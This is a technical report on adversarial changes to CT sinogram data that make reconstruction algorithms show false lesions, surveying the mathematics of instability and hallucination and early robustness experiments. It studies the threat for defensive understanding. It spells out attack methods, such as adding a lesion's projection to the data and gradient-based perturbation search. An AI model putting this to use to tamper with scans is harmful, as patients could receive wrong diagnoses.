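# Small Changes to CT Projection Data That Create False Lesions, and the Risk of Wrong Diagnoses

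## How a CT image is computed and what an attack on its data is

Computed tomography (CT) produces cross-sectional images of the body from X-ray measurements. The scanner measures how much radiation passes through the body along many lines, and a program called the reconstruction algorithm calculates an arrangement of tissue that would account for those measurements. Radiologists read the calculated image and almost never look at the measurements.

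Anyone able to alter those measurements can therefore alter the image. Crude changes produce streaks and rings that a radiologist would recognise. This report concerns small changes computed to make a particular reconstruction algorithm produce an image of something the patient does not have, such as a lung nodule. Neural networks have a well-documented vulnerability to such changes, and manufacturers have sold reconstruction software that uses them since 2019. Older algorithms can be affected too.

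### From the X-ray tube to the sinogram

Take a single beam. The tube sends I₀ photons towards one cell of the detector, and I₁ of them arrive; the body absorbs or scatters the rest. Each centimetre of a given tissue removes a fixed fraction of the photons that reach it, so the count falls exponentially (the Beer–Lambert law):

I₁ = I₀ · e^(−p)

Here p is the tissue's attenuation added up along the whole path, which is the line integral of the attenuation coefficient μ. It is calculated as p = −ln(I₁/I₀), after the raw counts have been calibrated. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (Kiss, Biguri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual calibration, which subtracts the detector's reading with the beam off and divides by its reading with the beam on and nothing in the way.

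*LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction* (Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses an attenuation coefficient of 20 per metre for water, which corresponds to a photon energy of about 60 kiloelectronvolts. With this coefficient, 20 centimetres of water gives p = 4, so fewer than two photons in a hundred get through.

Each ray yields one value of p, the total attenuation along its path. This value does not show where on the path the dense tissue lies, so the tube and detector rotate around the patient and repeat the measurement from many angles. The sinogram, also called projection data, plots the values of p with the ray's distance from the centre on one axis and the angle on the other. It is named after the sine curve that a single dense point traces as the scanner turns.

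The finished image shows attenuation in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale that puts water at 0 and air at −1,000:

HU = 1000 · (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

One Hounsfield unit is about a thousandth of the attenuation of water. A lesion in soft tissue may differ from its surroundings by only a few tens of units.

To calculate an image, the algorithm treats the slice as a grid of pixels with unknown values. Line integrals add up, so the whole measurement becomes a set of linear equations, which Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, write as

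f = Au + n

where u is the list of pixel values, f the sinogram and n the noise. The matrix A is the forward operator: it turns an image into the projection data which that image would produce. Each row of A belongs to one ray and holds, roughly, the length of the ray's path through each pixel. In LoDoPaB-CT, a public collection of more than 40,000 chest slices, an image has 362 × 362 pixels, or 131,044 unknowns. The simulated scanner records 513 detector positions at 1,000 angles, or 513,000 equations.

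The model is simpler than a hospital scanner. LoDoPaB-CT assumes parallel rays in a flat slice, while modern machines send out a cone of rays and slide the patient through the rotating gantry, so the X-ray source follows a spiral path around the body. The model also assumes a single photon energy, while real X-ray beams contain a mix. The sinograms in LoDoPaB-CT are simulated from finished hospital images because real sinograms are hard to get. Kiss and colleagues note that manufacturers treat raw measurements as proprietary. Gandikota and colleagues ran their attack experiments on this dataset, and the same limitations apply to much of the field.

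### Noise, dose and missing views

Photons arrive at random, so the count in a detector cell that receives N photons on average follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √N. Taking the logarithm then magnifies this noise wherever few photons get through. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) gives the variance of the noise in p as approximately e^p / I₀.

Real lesions make only small changes to the projection data. A lesion 1 cm across and 50 HU denser than the tissue around it adds about 0.01 to p on a ray that crosses it. LoDoPaB-CT assumes 4,096 photons per detector cell with no patient in the beam. Behind 20 cm of water, about 75 of them arrive, and the noise in p on a single ray has a standard deviation of about 0.12, more than ten times the lesion's contribution. *Degradation-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* assumes 100,000 photons,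 which lowers the noise to about 0.023, still more than twice the lesion's contribution. The lesion shows up in the image only because hundreds of rays cross it from different directions and the algorithm combines them.

X-rays can harm patients, so hospitals try to keep the dose as low as they can. Noise in the image falls with the square root of the number of detected photons, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. Each measured value then has a wider margin of error, so a wider range of images fits the measurements. Leuschner and colleagues describe the CT equations as ill-conditioned, meaning that small differences in the sinogram can become large differences in the image. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026), which tests reconstruction at counts from 1,000 photons down to 30, states that fewer photons make this amplification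 worse.

The other way to reduce dose is to measure from fewer angles, which can leave fewer equations than unknown pixel values. Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Comparison of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction Methods*, tested this with scans of apples. Fifty views of 1,377 values each gave 68,850 equations for 944,784 pixels. Infinitely many images satisfy such a system exactly, and any two of them differ by a member of the null space, the set of image changes that leave the projection data unchanged. With only two views, one network still produced a smooth, round apple with sharp edges, but it shared little with the real apple except its size and its core.

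Reconstruction algorithms use built-in assumptions to fill gaps in the measurements. The families of algorithms differ mainly in which assumptions they use and where in the computation they use them.

### Ways of computing the image

Filtered back-projection (FBP) is the standard formula for computing the image. It smears each measured value back across the image along the ray that produced it and adds up the results from all angles. This alone would blur the image, so a filter first boosts the fine detail in each projection. FBP is fast and requires almost no assumptions about the body. It is also linear, so the image computed from the sum of two sinograms is the sum of their images. However, the filter also boosts noise, and too few views leave streaks.

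Total variation (TV) reconstruction looks for the image u that makes

½‖Au − f‖² + R(u)

as small as possible. The first term measures how badly the image's own projections disagree with the measured ones. The second adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, with a weight that the user chooses. The result is an image that fits the data and consists mostly of even areas with few sharp borders. Here the assumption is explicit, and a mathematician can study what follows from it.

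Learned reconstruction replaces some or all of such rules with a neural network. Developers usually train the network on pairs of a noisy sinogram and a good image of the same slice, adjusting its parameters until its outputs are close to the good images on average. The simplest design keeps FBP and trains a network, often a U-Net, to clean up the FBP image. During reconstruction, this network receives only the FBP image, not the sinogram, so it does not check its output against the measurements.

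A fully learned method goes straight from sinogram to image, so the network must learn the scanner's geometry from examples. Leuschner and colleagues calculate that a single layer connecting every measurement to every pixel in LoDoPaB-CT would need about 67 billion parameters, so practical designs such as iRadonMap copy the structure of back-projection and train the rest.

Unrolled networks start from an iterative algorithm, such as gradient descent, that improves an image step by step, comparing its projections with the data each time. The designer fixes the number of steps and replaces the hand-written update with a small trained network. Learned primal-dual, the best-known example, contains the forward operator A and applies trained corrections to both the data and the image. It narrowly scored highest of the ten methods that Leuschner and colleagues compared on LoDoPaB-CT.

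Diffusion models are the newest family. Developers train a network to remove noise from CT images in many small stages. To reconstruct an image, the algorithm starts from random noise and removes it stage by stage, correcting the image at each stage to agree more closely with the sinogram. Because the starting noise is random, repeated runs on the same data give different images. Shi and colleagues tested ten such methods against seven others and found that diffusion models tend to produce realistic-looking fine detail that may differ from the true object. A radiologist can't check for these differences as the researchers did, because the true object isn't available for comparison.

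### Scores for a reconstruction

Three measures recur in this literature. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares a reconstruction with a reference image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference per pixel and L the range of values in the reference. At 20 decibels the typical error is a tenth of the range, at 40 a hundredth. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local averages, variances and patterns in small windows that slide across the two images. It usually lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical images.

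Both measures average over the whole picture, so they are poor at revealing a small false lesion. Suppose an image is perfect except for one false lesion, again 1 cm across and 50 HU too dense, in a LoDoPaB-CT slice whose values span 2,000 HU. The lesion covers about a thousandth of the pixels, and the PSNR is about 61 decibels. Good reconstructions in the experiments of Gandikota and colleagues reach only about 36 decibels without any attack, so the method's ordinary error is much larger than the error the lesion adds.

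Data consistency measures how closely Aû, the projections computed from the reconstruction û, agree with the measured sinogram f, so it needs no reference image. Ideally the disagreement is about as large as the noise. A much larger disagreement means that the image does not fit the measurements, and a much smaller one suggests that the algorithm has fitted the noise. A disagreement close to the noise level does not prove the image right, because with few views many wrong images fit equally well. Leuschner and colleagues add that important differences in the image may be faint in the sinogram.

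### What hospital scanners use

*Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) names hybrid iterative reconstruction as the current clinical standard. This method combines an FBP-type calculation with repeated corrections to the projections and the image, so most hospital images in 2025 and 2026 do not come from any of the methods above in pure form. Each large manufacturer has its own version. *A comparison of the image quality* (2025) lists ASiR from GE, AIDR 3D from Toshiba, SAFIRE from Siemens and iDose from Philips.

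Neural networks are taking over part of this work. According to *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images* (2025), GE's TrueFidelity became the first commercial product of this kind in 2019. In April 2026, Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared another GE product, True Definition DL. The hospital in *Reduced environmental impact in body CT imaging with deep learning reconstruction* (2026) used hybrid iterative reconstruction on its two older Philips scanners and a neural network on its two new ones, which is probably typical of the transition. None of these sources gives the share of the world's CT scans that are reconstructed with a neural network.

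Zhou and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer United Imaging, sort the products by where the network acts:

| Maker | Product | Where the network acts |
|---|---|---|
| GE HealthCare | TrueFidelity | On projection data |
| Philips | Precise Image | On projection data |
| Canon | AiCE, PIQE | On an image already reconstructed |
| United Imaging | CardioBoost (heart) | On projection data |
| United Imaging | AIIR (rest of the body) | Inside an iterative method |
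| AlgoMedica, ClariPi | PixelShine, ClariCT.AI | On an image from any maker's scanner |

This sorting is somewhat uncertain. *Quantitative Evaluation of Low-Dose CT Image Quality Using Deep Learning Reconstruction* (2025) also says that TrueFidelity processes sinograms, but it describes the training as matching low-dose images to high-dose images, which sounds more like a clean-up network.

Commercial networks also behave differently. Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026), in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, scanned the same test object on a Canon and a GE machine at twelve dose levels. As the dose fell, images from Canon's PIQE lost substantial sharpness, while those from GE's TrueFidelity stayed fairly stable. An attack that works on a university's U-Net may therefore fail or work better on either product.

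### What an attack changes

An attacker can make a CT examination give a false result by changing the projection data before reconstruction, the finished image, or the input to software that reads images. Adding or removing a lesion in the finished image does not involve the reconstruction algorithm. Most research on adversarial attacks in medicine concerns software that reads images, according to Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) is a recent example that targets a network trained to locate a test insert in CT images. As the researchers increased the change to the images, the network's estimate of the position drifted away from the insert. Such an attack can succeed even when the image looks the same to a person.

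This report is about changes to the projection data, whose effect has to pass through the reconstruction algorithm and appear in the image the radiologist reads. A phantom lesion is a structure in the reconstructed image that looks like disease but is absent from the patient. (Medical physicists also use "phantom" in an unrelated sense, for a test object like the one Meier and colleagues scanned.) Hallucination is the wider term for any plausible structure in a reconstruction that the object does not contain, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose.

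An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an algorithm's input, computed to cause a chosen error or the worst possible error. For CT, it is an array δ of the same shape as the sinogram f, and the algorithm N receives f + δ instead of f. The attacker searches all patterns of a permitted size for the most damaging one, whereas ordinary noise changes the image randomly.

An untargeted attack tries to increase error anywhere in the image. Gandikota and colleagues look for the δ that maximises ‖N(f + δ) − N(f)‖₂, the distance between the attacked and the original reconstruction. A targeted attack changes a chosen place in a chosen way. Buğday and colleagues, who work on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), draw the desired detail onto the original reconstruction and mark the area it covers. Their attack then minimises the sum of two errors, the difference from the edited image inside the marked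 area and the difference from the original outside it. The same method works with a sinogram. Gandikota and colleagues use a different method for CT, in which a lung nodule classifier guides the change until a benign-looking nodule appears malignant, or the reverse. They chose a classifier made robust to attack because an ordinary one would have changed its output with no visible change in the nodule.

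The perturbation budget, ε, is the permitted size of the change, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure that size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Adding 0.001 to each of the 513,000 values in a LoDoPaB-CT sinogram gives an L-infinity norm of 0.001 and an L2 norm of about 0.72. Changing only one value, by 0.72, gives the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm 720 times as large. Gandikota and colleagues set L-infinity budgets of 1, 2.5 and 5 per cent of the sinogram's range of values.

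The usual search method is projected gradient descent. ("Projected" is a mathematician's word here and has no connection with X-ray projections.) It runs as follows:

1. Start with a δ of zero, or a small random one.
2. Reconstruct the image from f + δ and score how close it comes to the attacker's aim.
3. Calculate, for every value in the sinogram, whether a slight increase would improve or worsen the score.
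4. Move every value of δ a small step in the direction that helps.
5. Cut back any part of δ that exceeds the budget, and return to step 2.

Gandikota and colleagues ran 20 rounds for their main comparison of untargeted attacks, and Buğday and colleagues ran 150 rounds of a closely related procedure. The third step requires derivatives of the whole reconstruction algorithm, so Gandikota and colleagues assume the attacker knows the algorithm completely, including every parameter of the network.

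## Why a small change in the data can draw a lesion

An attacker can make a reconstruction algorithm produce a false lesion in two ways. One is to calculate what a real lesion would have added to the sinogram and add exactly that. The other is to exploit an instability in the algorithm, so that the whole lesion appears in the image even though the data changed less than a real lesion would have changed it.

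A small change to the projection data can create a false lesion in two ways. The change can add the signal a real lesion would produce, and every good reconstruction algorithm, old or new, will then show the lesion because the altered data match those of a patient who has it. The change can also exploit an instability in an algorithm that overreacts to certain patterns in the data, though a better algorithm could in principle prevent this. Much of the mathematics on hallucination covers both cases at once, so it takes care to tell which one a given theorem supports.

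### Writing the lesion into the data

Let d be an image that is zero everywhere except where the lesion should appear. Its projections, A·d, are the lesion projection. Adding them to the sinogram f = Au + n gives

f + A·d = A(u + d) + n

The right-hand side is the sinogram of a patient with the lesion, except that the noise differs very slightly because a real lesion would have absorbed about 1 per cent of the photons on its rays. Filtered back-projection is linear, so its new image is the old one plus a reconstruction of the lesion alone. TV and learned methods are not linear, but one that failed to show d here would also fail to show it in a patient who had it. The attacker needs to know the scanner's geometry but not the reconstruction algorithm. Checking data consistency does not help detect the attack, because the false image fits the altered data as well as a true image fits unaltered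 data.

The change is small. The lesion from the previous section, a disc 10 mm wide and 50 HU too dense, adds at most 0.010 to any line integral. Put it behind 300 mm of water in total, so that p is about 6, and send 100,000 photons along each ray. The noise in p is then

√(e⁶ / 100,000) ≈ 0.064

On a single ray, then, the lesion contributes less than a sixth of the noise. To see how much all the rays contain together, suppose that ten rays, 1 mm apart, cross the lesion in each view. The best way to combine them, if the noise is equal on all rays, is to weight each ray by the amount the lesion adds to it. The ratio of signal to noise is then the L2 norm of the lesion projection divided by the noise on one ray:

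| Views | L2 norm of A·d | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | about 13 |
| 60 | 0.20 | about 3 |

A lesion signal 13 times the noise leaves little doubt about whether the data contain the lesion, but a signal three times the noise is marginal. A slice this size has room for about 700 such discs, and noise alone would produce a false one of that strength in roughly every second slice. With 60 views, therefore, the image depends heavily on the assumptions built into the algorithm, and the attacker's other option makes use of those assumptions.

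### Changes that the scanner barely records

Two pixels and two rays are enough to show the difficulty. Both rays cross both pixels, at slightly different slants:

ray 1 = 1.005·u₁ + 0.995·u₂
ray 2 = 0.995·u₁ + 1.005·u₂

An even image (5, 5) gives the readings (10, 10). An image with a brighter left pixel, (6, 4), gives (10.01, 9.99). Brightening both pixels by 1 raises each reading by 2, but brightening one by 1 and darkening the other by 1 changes each reading by only 0.01. The factors 2 and 0.01 are the singular values of the matrix A. An algorithm that inverts A exactly divides by them, so an error in the readings that follows the pattern (1, −1) grows a hundredfold in the image.

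If the two rays crossed the pixels equally, the smaller singular value would be zero. The pixel values (5, 5) and (6, 4) would then give identical readings, and their difference, (1, −1), would lie in the null space. A real CT matrix has many singular values. The large ones correspond to broad differences in density and the small ones to fine detail. When a scan has few views, a large share of the singular values are zero. In the 50-view apple scans mentioned earlier, the null space has at least 875,934 dimensions.

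A dense lesion alone never lies entirely in the null space, because it adds a positive amount to every ray that crosses it. To cancel that amount, something else in the image has to become darker, as the right-hand pixel does in (6, 4). In a full slice with few views, the darkening can spread thinly over a wide area where a reader would hardly notice it. For CT, the "details" in the theorems below are best pictured as a lesion together with a faint pattern that cancels most of its projection.

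### Accuracy costs stability

Suppose an algorithm reconstructs both two-pixel images correctly. The images are 1.41 apart in the L2 norm, but their readings are only 0.0141 apart. Somewhere between the two sets of readings, the algorithm must therefore multiply changes by at least 100. This holds for any architecture or training, because it follows from both reconstructions being correct.

The attacker's advantage depends on how the algorithm's image changes as the data move from those of a healthy scan to those of a scan with a lesion. With an exact inverse, the image changes in proportion to the data. To turn (5, 5) into (6, 4), the attacker must add the full change of (0.01, −0.01), which is the lesion's projection, so instability doesn't reduce the change needed. Filtered back-projection with many views behaves in much the same way.

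Suppose a network was trained only on the images (5, 5) and (6, 4), and outputs whichever fits the readings better. It reconstructs every training image perfectly, but a change of (0.0051, −0.0051) in the readings, barely more than half the lesion projection, produces the complete lesion. If noise has already pushed the readings close to the point where the output switches, a far smaller change is enough. (A real network is continuous, so its output would climb steeply there instead of jumping.) The false image no longer fits the data exactly, but the mismatch is only about half the lesion projection, which ordinary noise can easily hide.

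Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove the general result; "kernel" is another name for the null space. SIAM Review published a revised version in 2025. Their theorem concerns a continuous algorithm N, two images u and u′, and a tolerance t that satisfy three conditions:

‖N(Au) − u‖ < t
‖N(Au′) − u″‖ < t
‖A(u − u′)‖ ≤ t

Here u″ is the image that N produces, to within t, from the data of u′. If N is accurate on both images, u″ is simply u′. It follows that some change to the data Au, no larger than t, moves the output by at least

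(‖u − u″‖ − 2t) / t

times its own size. The proof takes one line: the two outputs are at least ‖u − u″‖ − 2t apart, and the two inputs at most t. For the two-pixel images, with t = 0.0141, the bound is 98. Continuity extends it to all data in a small ball around Au, so the trouble is not confined to one freak sinogram.

This holds for any continuous algorithm, with or without a neural network, and needs no statistical model of patients or noise. But the bound uses the same t for errors in the image and errors in the data, which have different units in CT, so it has no clinical meaning until someone chooses a scale for each.

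The theorem also covers hallucination. There is a change e, no larger than t, for which N(Au + e) is within t of u″. In the proof, Gottschling and colleagues choose e = A(u′ − u). If N is accurate on both images and u′ is the patient with an added lesion, e is exactly the projection of the lesion. In this case the theorem proves that an attacker can write the lesion into the data, which was already clear, but it does not provide an attack that needs a smaller change.

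A cheaper attack needs the theorem's other case, in which N is accurate on u and badly wrong on u′. A harmless neighbour of the patient's true image then comes out with a false structure, and the small difference between the two sinograms is enough to produce that structure. But here the bad error on u′ is an assumption of the theorem. Whether a particular network makes such errors close to a particular patient's data is a matter for experiment. (Gottschling and colleagues also prove that random noise has some chance of doing the same damage, without a general figure for how large that chance is.)

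Developers can trade some of a network's accuracy for stability by adding noise to the measurements it is trained on. Gottschling and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on simulated MRI data, training three networks on the same images with no noise, a little noise or a lot of noise in the measurements. The networks trained with more noise were more stable but less accurate.

### Stable algorithms can draw false lesions too

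It would be tempting to conclude that a stable algorithm is safe. Another theorem in *The troublesome kernel* rules this out. Suppose N never multiplies a change in the data by more than L. Suppose also that a detail d leaves a faint trace, ‖A·d‖ ≤ t, and that N reconstructs the image u + d with an error of at most t. Then for every change e of size up to t,

N(Au + e) = u + d + z, where ‖z‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)·t

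The data Au + e, from the patient without the lesion, and A(u + d), from the patient with it, differ by at most 2t, so N's outputs differ by at most 2Lt. N's error on u + d adds at most another t, so its output from Au + e is within 2Lt + t of u + d, the image with the lesion. N therefore draws the lesion in the patient without it because it accurately reconstructs the patient with it. This can happen without an attacker, since e may be zero.

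The theorem is informative only when (1 + 2L)·t is much smaller than the detail. In the two-pixel example, an exact inverse has L = 100 and the permitted error z is larger than the lesion itself, so the theorem rules nothing out. The exact inverse does get both images right, but it is unstable. An algorithm with a small L avoids this instability but has to get one of the two patients' images wrong.

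Gottschling and colleagues showed this on CT. They trained a network on ordinary CT images and one slice to which they had added the word "SIAM", designed to leave only a weak trace in the data from 50 equally spaced views. The network reproduced the word correctly in that slice, but it also drew the word when given data from the original slice, which didn't contain it. A similar experiment used a brain MRI with two added details, a Mickey Mouse figure in the null space and a thumb that left a strong trace in the data. When given data from the original MRI, which had neither detail, the network drew only the Mickey Mouse figure.

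Both experiments confirm the mechanism, but they do not show how often it happens with real nodules, because the researchers designed the details for the purpose and put them into the training images themselves. The paper also proves that every family of networks includes one that meets the conditions of the theorem. This existence proof is valid, but it uses a network that has a last layer of zeros and outputs u + d regardless of the data, so it is weak evidence about networks that anyone would use.

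A further theorem covers any algorithm that is accurate on a finite set of images, which may include both the training set and the test set. For any such algorithm, there are infinitely many larger collections containing that set on which it hallucinates with probability at least 1 − q, where q is the chance that an image drawn from the collection belongs to the original set. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the high probability comes from how Gottschling and colleagues build the collection. They take one training image and add many versions of it, each containing a detail that barely affects the data. The algorithm returns something close to the original image for all of them, so it loses the detail every time. Nobody has shown that chest scans form a collection of this kind. The proof also multiplies the detail by complex numbers, which suits MRI better than CT, where images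 are real-valued.

The theorem still shows that good scores on a training set and a test set do not rule out false or missing details in other patients, and the reason is not ordinary overfitting. It also shows that someone who knows the collection can avoid the hallucinations with a procedure that may choose a different network for each sinogram.

### What classical methods guarantee

Older methods have explicit stability guarantees, and these come at a price that the two-pixel example makes easy to see. Tikhonov regularisation chooses the image that minimises

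½‖Au − f‖² + λ‖u‖²

where the second term discourages large pixel values and λ sets its weight. del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, give the bound on how far two reconstructions can differ:

‖u₁ − u₂‖ ≤ max [s / (s² + 2λ)] · ‖f₁ − f₂‖

The maximum is over the singular values s of A. For any scanner, the multiplier is at most 1/(2√(2λ)), so the user can make it as small as desired by raising λ. In the two-pixel case, setting λ = 0.005 reduces the largest multiplier from 100 to 0.99.

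If an attacker adds the full projection of a lesion to the data, the lesion barely appears in this reconstruction, but neither does a real one. The method keeps s²/(s² + 2λ) of each component of the true image, which is 99.75 per cent of the overall brightness but only about 1 per cent of the difference between the pixels. Del Aguila Pla and colleagues make the general point that a larger λ adds bias, and they want to compare the stability of algorithms only after tuning each one for its best performance. That is the right comparison for medicine, because a very stable image that leaves out the lesions would be useless for diagnosis.

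Sparse methods, including TV reconstruction, try to avoid this dilemma by assuming that the image is simple, meaning that it has few non-zero coefficients. Compressed sensing theory guarantees stability for methods that minimise the sum of absolute coefficients if A has the restricted isometry property. Roughly, this means that A nearly preserves the size of every simple image, so two different simple images can never have nearly equal data. Gottschling and colleagues therefore conclude that sparse methods avoid most of the problem when A satisfies a related condition.

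The condition is demanding, and mathematicians have proved it mainly for random measurements, whereas the rays of a CT scanner follow a fixed geometry. Gottschling and colleagues also cite experiments in which worst-case noise degraded images from sparse methods, though arguably less dramatically than images from some networks. The theory therefore does not guarantee that TV reconstruction is stable in hospital CT.

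Between the Tikhonov and sparse cases, del Aguila Pla and colleagues study penalties that sum the p-th powers of the coefficients. For p above 1 and up to 2, the image changes by at most a constant times the change in the data, and the constant depends on the range of data considered. Above 2, the guarantee weakens. At p = 3, the limit on the image change is proportional to the square root of the change in the data, so making an attack a hundred times smaller lowers the limit only tenfold. These results do not carry over directly to TV reconstruction, because the proofs require a transform that can be undone, and taking differences between pixels discards the overall brightness.

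Networks can also have guarantees. In *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems*, Lerma Pineda and Petersen (2022) assume that the possible solutions form a set with only k degrees of freedom, measured with D readings, and that on this set a small difference in the readings always means a small difference in the solution. They prove that, under these conditions, some network approximates the inverse map from readings to solution and reduces the average squared effect of small random noise by a factor of about k/D.

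Lerma Pineda and Petersen's proof assumes that very different images do not have nearly equal data, so it does not contradict Gottschling and colleagues. The proof also shows why an attacker is more dangerous than noise. Random noise mostly moves the data away from the set of possible readings, and the network suppresses changes in those directions. An attacker can choose a change along the set, towards the readings of a patient with a lesion, which the network does not suppress. Lerma Pineda and Petersen apply their theory to problems such as recovering a density from gravity measurements, but not to CT.

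### How large a false detail has to be

Even the best possible algorithm must make some errors when different patients fit the same data. If the scanner cannot distinguish (5, 5) from (6, 4), any single answer is at least 0.7 away from one of them. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is (5.5, 4.5), which shows half a lesion whichever patient was scanned.

*On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general bound. It defines the kernel size as the largest distance between two possible images that can produce the same data, given the permitted noise. The smallest possible worst-case error for any method is between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. The method that achieves it returns the centre of the images that fit the data, or in some cases several equally good centres.

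Ordinary training rewards a network for reproducing whichever of (5, 5) or (6, 4) is in the training set, rather than for returning the centre. A matching theorem in *The troublesome kernel* shows that, for some collections of images, every sufficiently stable algorithm with a small enough training error falls short of the best worst-case performance. Again, the theorem shows only that such collections exist.

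In May 2026 Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extended the theory and made parts of it computable. They consider algorithms whose output is consistent, meaning that its projections match the measured data to within a noise radius r. Such an algorithm can hallucinate a detail d only if

‖A·d‖ ≤ 2r

The projections of the true and false images both lie within r of the same data, so they are at most 2r apart. A consistency check therefore limits the attacker to details whose effect on the projections is small compared with the noise.

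For the 10 mm lesion, this limit is weaker than it looks. With 1,000 views, the lesion projection has a norm of 0.82. The noise on the 10,000 rays that cross the lesion has a norm of about 6.4, so a radius large enough to allow for ordinary noise also allows for a change several times the size of the lesion projection. Yet a test for that shape at that place detects the lesion in the same data at 13 times the noise. The two results are consistent because the radius limits only the size of a pattern, not its shape. It therefore allows noise in the exact shape of a lesion, which practically never occurs by chance but which an attacker would create on purpose.

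Iagaru and colleagues also give upper and lower bounds on the size of a false detail. They define the diameter as the largest distance between any two realistic images that fit the measured data to within r. If an algorithm is consistent and its outputs are realistic, no false detail can be larger than the diameter. If its outputs for the same data also lie close together, then for any size below half the diameter, at least one possible patient gets an image that is wrong by at least that amount and is at least as close to the true image of a different, realistic patient as to their own. The same applies to an algorithm whose output hardly changes with the noise. Neither bound depends on whether the method is TV, Bayesian or a diffusion model. Reducing the diameter requires changing the problem itself, for example by measuring more or lowering the noise.

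To estimate the diameter, the researchers compute the projections of every image in a database, keep the images whose projections match the measured data to within the noise, and find the two that differ most. As the database grows, the estimate rises towards the true diameter, provided that the database samples every kind of possible image. Because the estimate never exceeds the true diameter, the researchers can use it to show that an error of some size is unavoidable, but not to give the guarantee a hospital would want, that larger errors are impossible.

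The tests used handwritten digits, MRI and satellite images, but not CT. On the digits, a network that sharpened blurred images produced no hallucinations in 100 noise-free test images, but produced more as the noise increased. The database search failed on brain MRI because Iagaru and colleagues found no two slices, among more than 16,500, that matched closely enough. Whole medical images are probably too varied for this method at present. The search did work on satellite images after the researchers cut them into small patches.

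For MRI, they used a manual method that needs only a known linear forward operator and so could be tried on CT. They took a detail from one scan, kept only its null-space part, and blended it into another scan. If the result still looks realistic, no one can tell from the measurements whether the detail is there. With one-eighth of the MRI measurements, added or removed blood vessels passed this test, and so did a pineal cyst, a small fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain. The U-Net's reconstructions showed no sign of the cyst. A larger mass did not pass in the same way, because much of it lay outside the null space and the rest looked quite different from the original. No consistent algorithm could therefore have falsely produced that mass from those data.

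Whether an algorithm can draw a false lesion therefore depends on the lesion as well as the algorithm, and the theory does little to identify which lesions matter. Every bound here measures a detail by its norm, and a faint streak across the whole slice can have the same norm as a compact nodule. None of the theorems gives the share of false structures that a radiologist would mistake for disease. Iagaru and colleagues get closer by measuring error only inside a chosen region, but they leave medical experts to determine how large an error is dangerous there.

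## Experiments that try to spoil the whole image

Researchers can prove mathematically that unstable algorithms exist, but they have to attack a trained network to find out how unstable it is. They mostly use untargeted attacks, which are designed to maximize the error over the whole image. A large error reveals an instability that an attacker might also use to create a false lesion, although the error itself may not look like one.

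The main CT experiments appeared between 2018 and 2023. The two most thorough reached opposite conclusions about whether neural networks are more fragile than classical methods.

### Attacks on networks alone

In limited-angle CT, the scanner turns through only part of the circle it needs, so many rays are missing and the FBP image has a distorted outline. For *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography* (2018), Huang, Würfl and colleagues trained a U-Net to repair such images. They simulated noise-free scans over 120 degrees, using 221 slices from 17 patients. They then tested the network on data from another patient, to which they had added an artificial lesion 6 mm across and 200 HU denser than its surroundings. The network restored both the body's outline and the lesion.

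Then the researchers added ordinary Poisson noise at a level corresponding to 100,000 photons per detector cell. The lesion almost disappeared, and the network's output showed a realistic skin surface up to 1 cm from its true position. Retraining the network on noisy data brought the lesion back, though it looked smoother. Finally, they computed a perturbation meant to remove the lesion and kept it especially small at the lesion. The lesion vanished from the output of both the original and the retrained network.

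The misplaced skin comes from an extreme case. Limited-angle data contain almost no information about some edges, so no algorithm can reliably locate them from the data alone. The noise that moved the skin was in the projection data, but the perturbation that removed the lesion changed the image that the U-Net received. The attack therefore does not show whether a small change to the sinogram could also remove the lesion.

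The best-known work in this field is *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019), published in PNAS in 2020. It covers four MRI networks and two CT networks. The CT networks, Ell-50 and Med-50, use the same U-Net design to clean up FBP images from 50 views. Ell-50 was trained on 475 simulated images of ellipses, and Med-50 on 475 CT images of patients.

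The attack looks for a change r to the image, and the data then change by A·r. It tries to make

½‖N(Au + A·r) − N(Au)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

as large as possible. The first term rewards damage to the reconstruction and the second penalises a large r, without setting a fixed limit. Working with images let the researchers show the altered image beside the original, so that a reader can see how little it changed. But a small r does not mean a small change in the data, or the reverse, because the scanner records broad patterns much more strongly than fine ones.

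Under this attack, Med-50 produced severe artefacts, although Antun and colleagues call it only moderately unstable compared with three of the MRI networks. Ell-50 failed a different test, in which the researchers added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to an image. None of them appeared in the reconstruction. Ell-50 omitted real details rather than adding false ones, which is not very surprising in a network trained only on ellipses. Both networks also did worse when given more views than in training.

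Antun and colleagues also gave the altered data to a classical method that combines TV with shearlets, another way of describing edges. Its images had none of the artefacts, so the researchers concluded that the artefacts came from the networks and not from the difficulty of the reconstruction problem. The comparison is weak because they had computed each perturbation to disrupt a network and never searched for one that would disrupt the classical method.

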